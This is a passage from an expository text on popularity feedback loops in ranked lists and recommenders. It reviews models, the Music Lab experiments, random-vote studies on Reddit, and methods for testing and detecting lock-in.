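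Earlier reasoning covered only the case in which every trial of the good option fails, which almost never happens with A's 30 per cent success rate and a hundred trials. The new bound is far higher, but its constant is unspecified, so it shows how the risk shrinks but not what the percentage is. For larger differences in quality, the bound falls exponentially as the trial grows. When the worse option does win, every later visitor gets it, so the total loss rises in proportion to traffic.

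Banihashem and colleagues also modeled visitors who are optimistic or pessimistic about options with short records. A fixed amount of optimism makes failure rarer but does not eliminate it. Standard bandit algorithms avoid the problem by increasing the amount of optimism as the number of visitors grows. Even a small minority of optimists helps a great deal, because everyone else can see the results of what they try. Pessimism does not give this protection, which is a risk when designers rank new items by a cautious lower estimate of their success rate.

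Greedy choice can work well under special conditions. If visitors differ enough in what suits them, they may keep testing all the options between them. If a catalogue has very many nearly optimal items, losing a few hardly matters. Neither condition holds for a page with two recipes and visitors who all judge food alike.

This model leaves out people who come back. Someone who plans to order five dinners has a selfish reason to try an unfamiliar dish first. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, studied a model in which each visitor makes several choices in a row and plans them as well as possible from everything known so far. On each turn, the visitor can try one of two options with unknown success rates, at a small cost, or skip. Learning still fails with positive probability, and the expected loss grows in proportion to the number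 of visitors, whether visitors care about the total, the best or the worst of their results.

An early lead can become permanent because each person has only a limited number of choices to plan. Suppose two out of twenty diners liked a doubtful dish, while the favourite has a steady success rate of 25 per cent. Someone with three dinners to plan could get at most two more successes from the doubtful dish before choosing the last dinner. That would raise its record to four out of twenty-two, or 18 per cent, which is still below the favourite's. Nobody with three dinners to plan therefore tries the doubtful dish, and its record never changes.

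The proven minimum chance of failure shrinks exponentially as visitors get more choices, but how the true chance changes is an open question. In one exception, visitors learn which option is better if they cannot skip, care only about their best result and break ties at random. After one success they have nothing left to gain or lose, so they sometimes explore by accident.

### When following popularity helps

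The two-recipe page assumes that people judge each item separately. In the simulation by Nematzadeh and colleagues, following popularity raised the average quality of choices only when attention was moderately concentrated on the top of the ranking. When people spread their popularity-based choices widely over the list, following popularity only lowered the average. In the 2018 version, with 100 million choices among 1,000 items, average quality was highest when about 30 per cent of choices were based on popularity, a slightly smaller share than in the 2017 version.

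Even at that optimum, the order of the items became somewhat less accurate because some weaker ones became too popular. And 70 per cent of choices still followed quality regardless of rank, which is more independent judgement than most websites can count on.

*Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets* (Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues, 2022) uses a different model and reaches almost the opposite conclusion about strong popularity weighting. In this model, each user inspects a few items and picks the best of them. The chance of inspecting an item is proportional to 1/rank^α, so a larger α concentrates attention on the top-ranked items. The paper examines how many items each user must compare to guarantee that popularity ends up in the same order as quality.

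If α is zero, the selection is random and comparing two items is enough, though many users then have to choose between two poor ones. When α is above 0 and at most 1, which the paper calls the harmful regime, the number of items users must compare grows without limit as the catalogue grows. On a service with 100 films and an α of about 0.5, they would have to compare at least nine. When α is above 1, comparing a fixed and usually small number is enough for a catalogue of any size. When α is very large, comparing two is enough again, but the best item then takes almost all the choices.

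Mild popularity weighting can be worse than strong weighting because the strength of the weighting affects which items users see together. Suppose the second-best film is currently more popular than the best. Under mild weighting, users often see the second-best film next to a weaker one and choose it. They see the best film less often, and seldom see the top two together. Under strong weighting, they nearly always see both and choose the better one, so the best film becomes the more popular of the two.

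The two models disagree because they make different assumptions about what people do at the top of a list. In the simulation by Nematzadeh and colleagues, users who choose by popularity don't judge quality, whereas users in the other model inspect what the ranking offers and always recognise the best item. This assumption also affects the result for recipes A and B. If people noticed each slot independently and always voted for the better of the recipes they noticed, B could stay on top only while fewer than about 47 per cent noticed the second slot, compared with the earlier limit of 60 per cent. With the original 45 per cent, B would still narrowly stay on top.

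Mistakes in this model mostly affect the best items. With ten items, two comparisons per user and an α of 1, only four final orders are possible, and they differ only in the top three places. When users compared too few items to guarantee the correct order, simulations reached wrong orders about as often as the right one, even when all items started equal.

An early lead becomes permanent more easily when some people take the most popular item without comparing. Gaeta and colleagues calculated this effect for a list in random order with the bestseller marked. With 100 items, the second-best can stay on top if just over 0.02 per cent of users take the bestseller without comparing and everyone else compares two items. If popularity also determines what the others see, the best item is no longer guaranteed to win once half of all users simply take the bestseller, however many items the rest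 compare. A "most popular" badge may therefore do more harm than the order of the list.

Germano and Sobbrio (2016), in *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)*, asked when ranking websites by popularity helps people find the answer to a factual question, such as whether to vaccinate a child. Their searchers have some private information but also like websites that agree with them. Ranking by popularity beat random order if the private information was reliable enough and the taste for agreement was not too strong. Personalised rankings often did worse than both a shared popularity ranking and a random one, because they limited how much people could learn from others' clicks. They restrict this result to questions with the same right answer for everyone, and expect that a suitable personal ranking might do better for choosing a restaurant.

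### Biases that do not depend on luck

An early burst favours whichever item happens to receive it, whereas other distortions push in the same direction every time.

Germano and Sobbrio found that a group of websites with the same message can attract more total traffic when there are fewer of them. *The few-get-richer* proves this in a simpler model. Suppose there are three left-leaning news sources and seventeen right-leaning ones, and that without a visible ranking, a neutral reader would be equally likely to click on either side. Each left-leaning source then has a 1 in 6 chance of getting the click, and each right-leaning source has a 1 in 34 chance. When the sources are equally visible, a left-leaning one therefore attracts about 5.7 times as many clicks from neutral readers as a right-leaning one.

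This number plays the same role as the quality ratio did for A and B. If it exceeds the attention ratio between neighbouring places, each left-leaning source overtakes any right-leaning one directly above it. In the long run the three occupy the top three places and take more than half of all clicks, provided only a small share of readers strongly prefer one side. This happens even if none of them is better than the others or starts with a burst. In simulations with twenty sources, the researchers put one group at the bottom and varied its size. The group still drew more clicks when it had few sources than when it had many, even when readers who preferred the other side outnumbered its own supporters by seven to one.

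The strength of the effect depends on how neutral readers choose sources. The effect is at full strength if they choose a side first and then a source, and weaker if they treat all twenty sources alike, although left-leaning readers would still concentrate their clicks on the same three.

A learned recommender can also drive away the people whose clicks would have corrected it. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that uses a numerical profile to assign each visitor to one of two taste groups, then serves that group's content. Members of a group visit more often when the recommender classifies them correctly and less often when it doesn't. Because the recommender trains on whoever visits, a group that visits less has less influence on the next version, which can then misclassify more of its members.

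When the two groups' average profiles overlap, there is a threshold for the majority's share of users above which niche users start to drift away. If both groups currently visit equally often, it is

threshold = N / (N + C)

where N is the squared length of the niche group's average profile and C is its overlap with the majority's, both adjusted for how much individual profiles vary. More overlap lowers the threshold. If the average profiles are far enough apart for C to stay negative, the model keeps both groups whatever their sizes. It never loses both at once.

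The favoured group can drive the other out without being a majority. In one simulated setting, the threshold was 35 per cent of users, so one group left completely when the two were equal in size, but both stayed when the favoured group made up only 25 per cent. The threshold also moves as people change how often they visit. In another run with equal groups, it started at 53 per cent and both groups visited more and more, but the niche group still left after the threshold fell to 49 per cent, so early growth in both groups' activity did not guarantee that both would stay.

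Shashidhar and colleagues compared the model with about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Nearly half of the users who listened mainly to niche music stopped using the service for at least 30 days, as did about a quarter of those who listened mainly to popular music. When the researchers fitted the model to these records, it also predicted that niche users would leave. This agrees with their explanation but does not establish it, since niche listeners may have left because the catalogue lacked their music or because they already used several services. The model's two fixed groups are also much cruder than real taste.

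### Where real systems differ

The urn theorem assumes a fixed set of items, but most sites constantly add new ones and many lower the rank of old ones. With a formula like Lemmy's, in which age eventually outweighs almost any score, no post stays on top forever, but an early lead can still last for an item's whole useful life. On the page where 70 per cent of visitors notice the second slot, A is sure to overtake B eventually, but when A is five likes behind, this takes about 170 visits on average. If the site replaced both recipes after fifty visits, B would more often than not have led the whole time. For a page of short-lived items, the time needed to catch up matters as much as the lock-in condition.

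The meaning of a vote count also depends on the item's age. An item may rank low because it is new and nobody has seen it yet, or because it is old and thousands have seen it without voting for it. The condition for A and B treats both cases alike, since it uses only the current order and the two qualities. An engineer who applies it to a live list should therefore compare items of similar age and use attention figures from the period when they competed.

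The theorem also assumes that gains depend only on rank order. But visitors often see the counts themselves, and a lead of a thousand may persuade people when a lead of one would not. A large lead may then reinforce itself more than a small one, as in the Pólya urn. Votes that arrive through search engines or links from friends reduce the top slot's advantage if they reach items regardless of rank. The calculations for A and B also assume an endless supply of new voters, but a small site may run out of them.

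Personal feeds are the hardest case because they have no common first place. The same song may be first for one listener and absent for another, and a click in one feed can change thousands of others through the shared model, so no single attention ratio describes the system. Differences in taste cause problems even on a shared list. When Gaeta and colleagues gave groups of users conflicting preferences, comparing more items did less to narrow down the possible final orders, and there was no longer a single order of quality to check them against. For a personal feed, the lock-in condition can still describe two items competing within one fairly uniform group of users, but it cannot be used to check whether the recommender put the right people in that group.

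## Testing by experiment how far placement decides popularity

The owner of a ranked page sees only one history of its rankings. A song that has topped a chart for a year may be the best one there, or it may have had a lucky first week, and the chart looks the same either way. To find out which, someone has to change the songs' placement or run the same market several times.

Researchers test this in three main ways. *Random ordering* shows each visitor the items in a new random order. On the recipe site, every dish would then spend about the same time in every place. Researchers could compare likes between dishes to see which ones people prefer, and between first and tenth place to measure the effect of position. However, visitors have to scroll past weak recipes. Shuffling also stops the feedback loop, so researchers can't see where it would have led.

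*False votes or counts* test what an early burst does. The researcher adds a like to randomly chosen recipes, or displays wrong totals, and checks whether those recipes finish higher than the rest. This can be done on a live site with its usual users, but it deceives them. An extra like also changes both the number people see and the recipe's position, so the result combines the effect of people copying others with the effect of placement.

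A *parallel copies* experiment assigns visitors at random to several versions of the site, each with the same recipes and all like counts starting at zero. Likes in one copy have no effect on the others. If the soup wins in one copy and the stew in another, quality cannot explain the difference. This design shows most directly how much of a final ranking is due to chance, but it needs many visitors, because a copy with 700 visitors produces only one final ranking.

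### Music Lab

The best-known experiment with parallel copies is Music Lab, described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). The researchers recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could play any song, rate it and then download it free. The software sent a fifth of them to an *independent world*, which displayed no download counts, and a tenth to each of eight *social worlds*, where they saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

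The researchers ran this set-up twice, each time with about 700 people in each social world and 1,400 in the independent world. Experiment 1 lasted 69 days and showed the songs in a grid of 16 rows and three columns, in a new random order for each participant. Experiment 2 lasted 83 days and showed them in a single column. The software sorted this column by downloads in the social worlds and kept the order random in the independent world.

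Both of the study's main measures start from a song's market share, which is its fraction of all downloads in one world. The *Gini coefficient* measures how unequal the shares are:

Gini = (sum of the gaps in share over all pairs of songs) / (number of songs)

Four songs with 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of downloads have a Gini of 0.25. If one of the four got every download, the Gini would be 0.75. The highest possible value rises with the number of songs and is about 0.98 for 48 songs.

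*Unpredictability* measures how much a song's share differs between worlds. The researchers averaged the gaps between a song's shares in every pair of worlds, then averaged the results over all 48 songs. A song with shares of 10, 4 and 1 per cent in three worlds has gaps of 6, 9 and 3 percentage points, so its unpredictability is 6 points. Some gaps would arise by chance even if nobody saw any counts. To measure this baseline, they split the independent group into random halves a thousand times and compared the halves.

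Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, give the main figures.

| | Experiment 1 (grid, random order) | Experiment 2 (column, sorted by downloads) |
|---|---|---|
| Gini in the eight social worlds | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Gini in the independent world | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Chance of playing the most downloaded song, social worlds | about 20% | almost 50% |
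| Chance of playing a song of middling popularity, social worlds | about 7% | about 5% |

In both experiments, success was more unequal and less predictable in the social worlds than in the independent one. Unpredictability in the social worlds was about 50 per cent higher in experiment 2 than in experiment 1, though the increase was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level (p ≈ 0.06).

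Experiment 1 isolated the effect of seeing the counts, because popular songs were no more likely than others to be in a good position. The counts alone made people about three times as likely to play the top song as a middling one. Experiment 2 also gave popular songs better positions, and the ratio rose to about ten.

Sorting may not account for the whole increase, because the layout also changed from a grid to a column. In the independent worlds, where the order was random in both experiments, the Gini fell from 0.24 to 0.19, which Salganik and Watts attribute to the new layout. This suggests that a column does not make success more unequal by itself. It may still make the top song more obvious than a grid would, so the column and the sorting could have reinforced each other. The share of women among participants also rose, from 36 per cent in experiment 1 to 74 per cent in experiment 2,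 because the recruiting notices had run in different places.

Quality still mattered a lot. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Averaged over the eight worlds, songs' ranks in experiments 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.93. But luck is easier to see in a single world, which is what a real market is. Salganik and Watts calculated how well someone could have predicted the songs' shares in one social world of experiment 2 from their shares in the independent world. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), guessing equal shares for all songs gave an error of 0.77, and knowing the independent shares only reduced it to 0.65.

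Not every early accident had a lasting effect. In one world of experiment 1, the seventh participant downloaded almost every song, a burst that gave no song an advantage over its rivals. This made the shares nearly equal for a while, but the effect faded, and that world finished with a Gini of 0.33, close to the others.

A third experiment reused the sorted column with 2,930 mostly older people in two social worlds and one independent world. Success was about as unequal as before but seemed more predictable. These participants each played about twice as many songs, which Salganik and Watts suspect kept good songs from going unnoticed. Different songs also succeeded. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, finished in the bottom half in six of the eight social worlds of experiment 2 but came fifth and sixth in the two new ones.

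### Turning the chart upside down

Music Lab's early leads arose by chance, so most of them were small. In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts created a large false lead. Of the 12,207 participants, an initial group downloaded songs without manipulation, which established a true order of popularity. The other 9,996 entered one of three worlds that started from this order. One world kept the true counts. In the other two, the researchers swapped the counts, so that the least popular song displayed the most popular song's total, the second least popular displayed the second most popular song's, and so on. From then on, the software counted new downloads accurately in all three worlds.

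For most songs, the false popularity became real. Weak songs that had moved up kept attracting downloads, and better ones that had moved down mostly stayed there. But the very best songs climbed back over time, so the chart as a whole did not stay inverted. The swap also led listeners to download fewer songs overall than in the world with true counts.

Nobody knows whether the other good songs would have recovered if the experiment had run longer. Van de Rijt, in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that popularity usually comes back into line with quality. He reanalysed earlier experiments that had at first given participants information heavily favouring worse options, and in every one the better options gained on the worse ones. He then ran a new experiment long enough for the outcome to settle, and the better option won every trial.

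These results don't rule out lock-in on a sorted page. *The marginal majority effect*, which van de Rijt co-wrote with Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, identifies a condition that allows it: an option's chance of being chosen jumps when it becomes more popular than its rival. A worse option can stay ahead permanently if the jump outweighs the difference in quality; otherwise, the better option catches up. A list sorted by votes creates such a jump because an item that overtakes its neighbour also takes its place. The outcome for recipes A and B depended on the same comparison of attention with quality.

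### Showing counts and sorting by them

Experiment 2 both displayed the counts and sorted by them, so a designer could not tell from it which to change. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) came closer to separating the effects of display and sorting in *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*. They recruited 1,621 unpaid volunteers through Google ads and showed them ten science stories in a column. Each person opened one story and chose whether to recommend it. The volunteers were split into 16 worlds of about 100 people, with four worlds for each of four ways of presenting the list. *Estimated quality* here means the share of a story's readers who recommended it. Pages that showed popularity used a bar beside each story instead of a number.

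| Order of stories | Popularity shown? | Gini | Top story's average share of recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| By number of recommendations | Yes | 0.57 | 50% |
| By estimated quality | Yes | 0.52 | 35% |
| By estimated quality | No | 0.45 | 27% |
| Random | No | 0.35 | 19% |

The middle rows differ only in whether people saw the bars, and showing the bars raised the top story's share by 8 percentage points. The top two rows differ only in how the stories were ordered, and sorting by recommendations instead of quality raised the share by 15 points. Sorting by recommendations also produced a different winner in each of its four worlds. In two of these worlds, the winner was the first story anyone recommended, which was not especially good. When the stories were sorted by quality and the bars were visible, two stories of about equal quality shared the wins.

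Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that visible popularity does not by itself make a market unpredictable, and that the damage depends on how the site ranks items. Their comparison is somewhat biased towards this conclusion, because they estimated quality from readers in all 16 worlds together. At any moment, every world that ranked items by quality therefore had the same ranking, and worlds that share a ranking tend to end up alike, whether or not the ranking is good. A live site also has only one world from which to estimate quality.

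The only combination the study did not test was sorting by recommendations with the bars hidden. Lerman and Hogg's earlier test of sorting by recommendations fills much of this gap, since participants saw no counts. According to Abeliuk and colleagues, who include both Lerman and Hogg, ranking alone made outcomes in that test as unequal and unpredictable as those in Music Lab. Hiding the counts on a page that still sorts by them is therefore unlikely to remove the loop.

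### A test with right answers

Music Lab measured a song's quality by how often people downloaded it when they could not see others' choices. But people choosing alone can be wrong, and seeing others' votes might help them. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) therefore measured quality by how much people learned.

The researchers hired 1,211 online workers for two short courses, one on programming and one on styles of painting. In each course, ten people answered practice questions and explained their answers. Groups of 25 then voted for the explanations they found helpful. Three groups saw the votes so far, with the explanations sorted by votes, and one group voted privately on a randomly ordered list. Next, about a hundred new learners per condition read the two explanations with the most votes for each question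 and took a test. Of two further sets of learners, one read the explanations that the researchers had graded highest and the other read explanations picked at random.

Learners who read the publicly chosen explanations reported significantly more learning than those who read the privately chosen ones (p ≈ 0.0005). They also reported more learning than those who read the researchers' choices, but this difference was no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. Test scores followed the same pattern, but the difference between public and private voting was not significant.

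This is a useful warning against assuming that independent votes always pick better items, but the evidence is weak. Learners rated their skill before and after the course in one survey at the end, so the measure of learning depends on memory. Outside professors graded the privately chosen explanations slightly higher, but not significantly. Only one group per course had voted privately, and if that group chose badly, testing more learners on its choices would not correct the error. The public groups also differed from the private one in both the order of the explanations and the visibility of votes, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

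### Random votes on Reddit

In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger tested the effect of early votes in an experiment on Reddit. Every two minutes from September 2013 to January 2014, their program picked a new post and randomly assigned it an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It cast any vote after a random delay of up to an hour. Four days later the program recorded the post's score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. They did the same with comments.

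The sample contained 93,019 posts. One early up-vote raised a post's final score by 11 per cent on average, and one down-vote lowered it by 5 per cent. Most posts finished with a score of 2 or less whether or not the program voted on them, so the up-vote mattered mainly for the few that became popular. It raised the chance of reaching 2,000 points by about 25 per cent compared with untouched posts. Delaying the vote by up to an hour made little difference.

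Comments reacted differently. An up-vote did not significantly raise their average score, but a down-vote lowered it by 37 per cent. Glenski and Weninger suspect that in a long discussion a single down-vote could push a new comment out of sight, because Reddit displayed only the top 200 comments on a post by default. The study's table lists 96,486 comments, though its introduction gives 128,316.

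On Reddit, a vote changes both a comment's displayed score and its position, so these effects could come from copying, placement or both. In an earlier experiment, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave random votes to comments on a smaller news site that sorted comments by age, so votes could not change their position. An up-vote still raised the final score significantly, which shows that copying alone can have an effect. A down-vote had little effect. This is consistent with the idea that down-voted comments on Reddit suffered because they lost their position, but the sites also differed in other ways. For example, members of the smaller site had friends on it.

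### Placement can change what people notice without changing their opinion

In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high position also makes a post look better. They collected screenshots of Reddit's r/popular list, each with ten posts, and rotated the posts so that each one appeared in every position. Rotation mostly keeps the same posts next to each other and needs only ten versions of each page, whereas showing every possible order would need more than 3.6 million. Half of the versions hid the up-vote and comment counts.

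Each of 585 participants saw three pages of posts. On each page, they picked one to three posts they wanted to read, then rated six posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality. Placing a post in the bottom half of the page rather than first lowered its odds of being picked by about 40 per cent. In the raw counts, participants picked the top post 36 per cent of the time and a post in the bottom half 23 per cent of the time. Only 27 participants said that position had influenced them. Position had no significant effect on any of the three ratings.

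Abeliuk and colleagues found the same pattern in behaviour. With the stories in random order, about 30 per cent of people clicked on whichever story was at the top, three times the average across positions. But once people had opened a story, its position made no detectable difference to whether they recommended it. The tests averaged only about 16 readers per story in each position, so they could have missed a modest effect.

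A popularity loop can form even when placement has no effect on readers' opinions. Suppose 40 per cent of people who open a story recommend it, wherever it appears. At the top of the page, with 30 per cent of clicks, it collects 120 recommendations per thousand visitors. With an average share of 10 per cent, it collects 40. A site that sorts by total recommendations will treat the story as three times as good when it appears at the top. Dividing recommendations by the number of people who opened the story gives 40 per cent in both cases, which is why Abeliuk and colleagues used this rate to estimate quality. The rate is less useful on sites where people vote without opening anything. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people voted on 73 per cent of posts without reading the content.

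The experiments disagree about the effect of visible counts. Chan and colleagues found that showing up-votes and comments had no significant effect on what people picked or how they rated it, but their estimate for picking was imprecise, compatible with anything from 23 per cent lower odds to 63 per cent higher. All ten posts were already hits, so people may have learned little from the counts about which to prefer. Hogg and Lerman, in contrast, found that people recommended a larger share of the stories they opened when they could see counts. Seeing counts also reduced the effort people spent evaluating stories, without lowering the quality of their recommendations.

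Music Lab's records slightly support Hogg and Lerman. In experiment 1, people in the social worlds downloaded 30.2 per cent of the songs they played, compared with 29.3 per cent in the independent world. The figures were 40.1 and 37.7 per cent in experiment 2, and 19.3 and 14.3 per cent in experiment 3. Some of this gap probably arose because the download counts led people to better songs, so the gap doesn't show that anyone liked a given song more. It is also much smaller than the effect of popularity on which songs people chose to play.

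### Running such a test on a live service

Paid participants in an artificial market don't behave quite like people using a site they care about. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) makes this point about simulated voting, and adds that ethics or cost often rules out randomized experiments on real platforms. The company that runs a platform has more freedom to experiment, because it controls the ranking and doesn't need to fake any votes.

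A service can measure the position effect by randomising visitors alone, showing a small share of them a shuffled page and comparing clicks by position. To measure lock-in, it also needs to give each group its own like counts and its own ranking, as in Music Lab, because groups whose likes go into the same totals produce a single shared history. If the service learns from clicks, each group also needs its own model, trained only on that group's data.

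Randomising items, as on Reddit, creates a different problem, because treated items can take likes from untreated ones. If a boost moves ten likes from untreated recipes to treated ones, the treated recipes gain ten and the others lose ten, so the comparison shows a gap of twenty although the site's total has not changed. This hardly matters with tens of thousands of posts, but on a page of ten items it can double the apparent effect. The same problem arises where items can sell out. *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments* (2026) compares randomising customers with randomising listings in a model of a booking site where each listing can take only one guest. When a guest in one group books a listing, the other group can no longer choose it.

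The number of copies matters more than the number of people in each. In the earlier calculation for recipes A and B, the worse recipe won 20 per cent of the time without any early burst. A company that ran five copies of that page would have a one in three chance of seeing the better recipe win all five, and might conclude that its ranking was sound. It would need 14 copies for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the worse recipe win at least once. Abeliuk and colleagues had only four copies of each design. From the differences they observed, they calculated that they would have needed 16 copies of each to distinguish quality order with visible bars from random order, and 50 to detect whether showing the bars affected unpredictability.

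Copies can be small. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026) describes an experiment with 128 separate markets for simple images and only 1,008 participants. Each market ran for 60 steps, with one person taking part at each step, and the same person could join up to eight markets. Using fewer participants saves a lot of money. Salganik and Watts estimated that paying the 17,271 people in their first three experiments $8 each would have cost about $138,000. But a small copy represents a site's low-traffic pages better than its front page, where thousands of people may vote within an hour.

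All copies should start with new items and counts at zero, since old totals already contain the effects of old placements. The test should then run until the measures stop changing, because stopping after a few hours would record mostly early noise. In Music Lab, inequality and unpredictability had levelled off by the time each social world had about 700 visitors. If items draw attention only briefly, the test can stop once most of them no longer do, as when Glenski and Weninger checked each post after four days.

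People also carry information between copies, which makes the copies more alike, so a test that doesn't control for this will understate the role of luck. Music Lab's software returned repeat visitors to the same copy, and the researchers excluded anyone who had heard about a particular song from a friend.

Any of these tests will leave someone worse off. According to the table's figures, Glenski and Weninger's program gave down-votes to more than 62,000 posts and comments, which probably hid some of the comments from view. A university ethics board approved the study, but Reddit had no part in it. A company can avoid down-votes, but raising one item still lowers another, and on a shop or music service this can cost the seller or musician money. The company can limit how long any item stays in a poor position, compensate sellers for lost income, and keep urgent items such as safety warnings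 out of the test. It should also delete test votes afterwards and restart the affected counts, because an early lead created by the test can outlast it.

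## Detecting the loop in the records of a live system

Someone who cannot randomise placement can still look for a loop in a site's logs. An outsider without the logs can save copies of a public page at regular intervals. Either way, the work has four steps:

1. Record each item's position, age and vote count over time, and how many people saw it if the logs contain that figure. Include items that never reached a visible position.
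2. Test whether items that have just received a burst of votes, clicks or comments then move up more often than similar items without one.
3. Test whether items that have just moved up then receive more activity than similar items that have not.
4. Ask what else could have caused both the climb and the activity, and look for records that would reveal it.

There is a loop only if steps 2 and 3 both give positive results. If only step 2 is positive, activity moves items, but their new position brings no further activity. If only step 3 is positive, position affects activity, but the ranking doesn't depend on activity, as on a page sorted by date.

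The records also have to be frequent enough to show which change came first. On Reddit's r/popular list, posts kept the same rank for about seven and a half minutes on average. Hourly copies of the list could not have shown whether comments had raised a post's rank or a higher rank had brought in the comments.

### Why a good start proves little

Early votes nearly always predict later ones, with or without a loop, because good items get more votes in both periods. The correlation that many analysts check first therefore does not by itself show a loop. Suppose a recipe site shuffles ten recipes for every visitor and hides the like counts, so no loop can form. The share of viewers who like each recipe rises in equal steps from 5 per cent for the worst to 50 per cent for the best. If 200 people see each recipe in the first week and another 200 in the second, the correlation between the two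 weeks' likes will be about 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

A simulation can remove differences in quality. Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated 1,000 users of a social network for 60 days. Each user saw a feed of ten posts and responded to one at random, so no post was better than any other. Posts older than 72 hours could not appear in feeds. The researchers correlated the number of reactions a post had received by a given age with the number of times it appeared in feeds afterwards.

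When the software sorted posts by reactions, this correlation reached 0.98 by the time posts were ten hours old. Under *collaborative filtering*, which recommends posts that users with similar histories liked, it stayed below 0.02 at every age. It levelled off at about 0.51 in a mixed feed that gave 60 per cent of places to posts from accounts the user followed and ordered both those posts and the rest by popularity.

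The 0.98 is partly built in, since the software turned reactions directly into places in the feed. The comparison between rules is more informative, because users behaved in the same random way under every rule, so only the rule can explain the difference between 0.98 and almost zero. Fewer than 2 per cent of posts ever appeared in a feed under popularity ranking, compared with 38 per cent when the newest posts came first.

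When a site changes its ranking rule, an analyst can try a rough version of this comparison by computing the correlation before and after the change. If the correlation barely changes, differences in quality probably account for most of it. A newest-first list is poorly suited to this comparison because items sink too soon to get much later exposure. In the simulation, Morini and colleagues could calculate the correlation under that rule only for posts about two hours old.

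The collaborative filtering result does not apply to real services, because random reactions gave the method no stable favourites to learn from. Morini and colleagues cite studies in which the method amplified popularity after training on ordinary logs, where a few items get most of the clicks.

### Testing both directions on Reddit

In their audit of r/popular, Chan and colleagues measured the correlations between votes, comments and rank, and also tested each half of the loop by *matching*, which compares items that were alike until one of them received a boost. They had saved 224,121 copies of the list between March 2022 and February 2023, containing 134,661 different posts, and drew their sample of 10,000 at random from these.

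To test whether comments raise rank, the researchers estimated how likely each post was to receive a burst of comments at a given moment, based on the post's age, title, rank, time at that rank and comment history. They sorted the records into 200 groups with similar probabilities and discarded groups in which posts with and without a burst still differed too much. Within each remaining group, they compared the ranks of posts with and without a burst at the next snapshot, about two minutes later. They tested the effect of rank on comments in the same way, using 100 groups.

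| Boost | Outcome | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| More than 11 comments in ten minutes | Odds of moving up | +10.6% |
| More than 11 comments in ten minutes | Odds of moving down | −11.6% |
| At least 24 comments in ten minutes | Odds of moving up | +11.4% |
| At least 24 comments in ten minutes | Odds of moving down | −17.8% |
| Climb of at least one place | Rate of new comments | +8.0% |
| Larger climb | Rate of new comments | +10.2% |

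The comparison group for the first four rows had at most 11 comments in ten minutes. The larger climb is at least five places in the paper's main text, but three in its appendix. The smaller burst of comments also raised a post's odds of staying in the top ten by 18 per cent, and the larger burst by 28 per cent. There was little evidence of an effect on staying in the top 25 or top 50.

These figures fit a loop, but a weak one through comments. In the audit's regression, a doubling of recent comments was associated with 7.3 per cent higher odds of moving up. The 8 per cent gain in comments from climbing one place is about a ninth of a doubling, which implies less than 1 per cent higher odds of climbing again. Small effects can accumulate, since the average post stayed in the top hundred for about 164 snapshots, or roughly six hours. Votes may also contribute more to the feedback than comments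 do. A doubling of recent votes was associated with 14.8 per cent higher odds of moving up, but the audit did not measure how a change in rank affected votes.

Chan and colleagues also checked whether the list favoured hostile discussions. They counted comments as undesired if a classifier labelled them toxic or if they had been removed, presumably by a moderator or bot. Climbing one place raised the number of undesired comments by 8.7 per cent, about the same as for comments overall, and had no significant effect on their share. A high share of undesired comments had no significant effect on whether a post moved up or down, except that posts with a very high share had 13 per cent higher odds of staying in the top ten.

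Comment rates fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and then dropped sharply. Posts at ranks 79 and 82 presumably differ little in appeal, so the sharp drop suggests that something about the page changes there. For example, the page may load more posts at that point. An analyst can check by following individual posts as they cross that rank. If a post loses activity when it falls below the rank and regains it when it rises again, its appeal is unlikely to be the reason.

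In December 2025, after the audit, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that new users would no longer see r/popular by default. He argued that it amplified the most active users instead of showing what was most popular, according to IBTimes UK's *Thousands Of Redditors React As Reddit Boss Declares r/popular 'Sucks'* (2025). Engadget's *Reddit is adding a 'for you' feed for recommendations* describes a later split of the main feed into personal recommendations and posts from communities the user has joined. Outsiders auditing a personal feed need records from many people's accounts, because no single copy of the feed shows where everyone saw a post.

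### What matching can miss

Matching removes only differences in the variables that researchers recorded and included. When an actor dies, posts about the actor may gain votes, rise in the ranking and attract comments within minutes, even if position has no effect on comments. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out hidden causes like this. They also did not match on votes, although recent votes were the strongest predictor of upward movement in their regression. Some of the extra comments after a climb may therefore come from the surge of interest that caused the climb.

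A test on Facebook advertising shows how large such errors can be. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) examined 663 campaigns with randomly chosen control groups, which gave a reliable estimate of each campaign's effect. They then set the control groups aside and used the same type of matching as the Reddit audit to compare people who saw an ad with similar people who happened not to. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user to match on.

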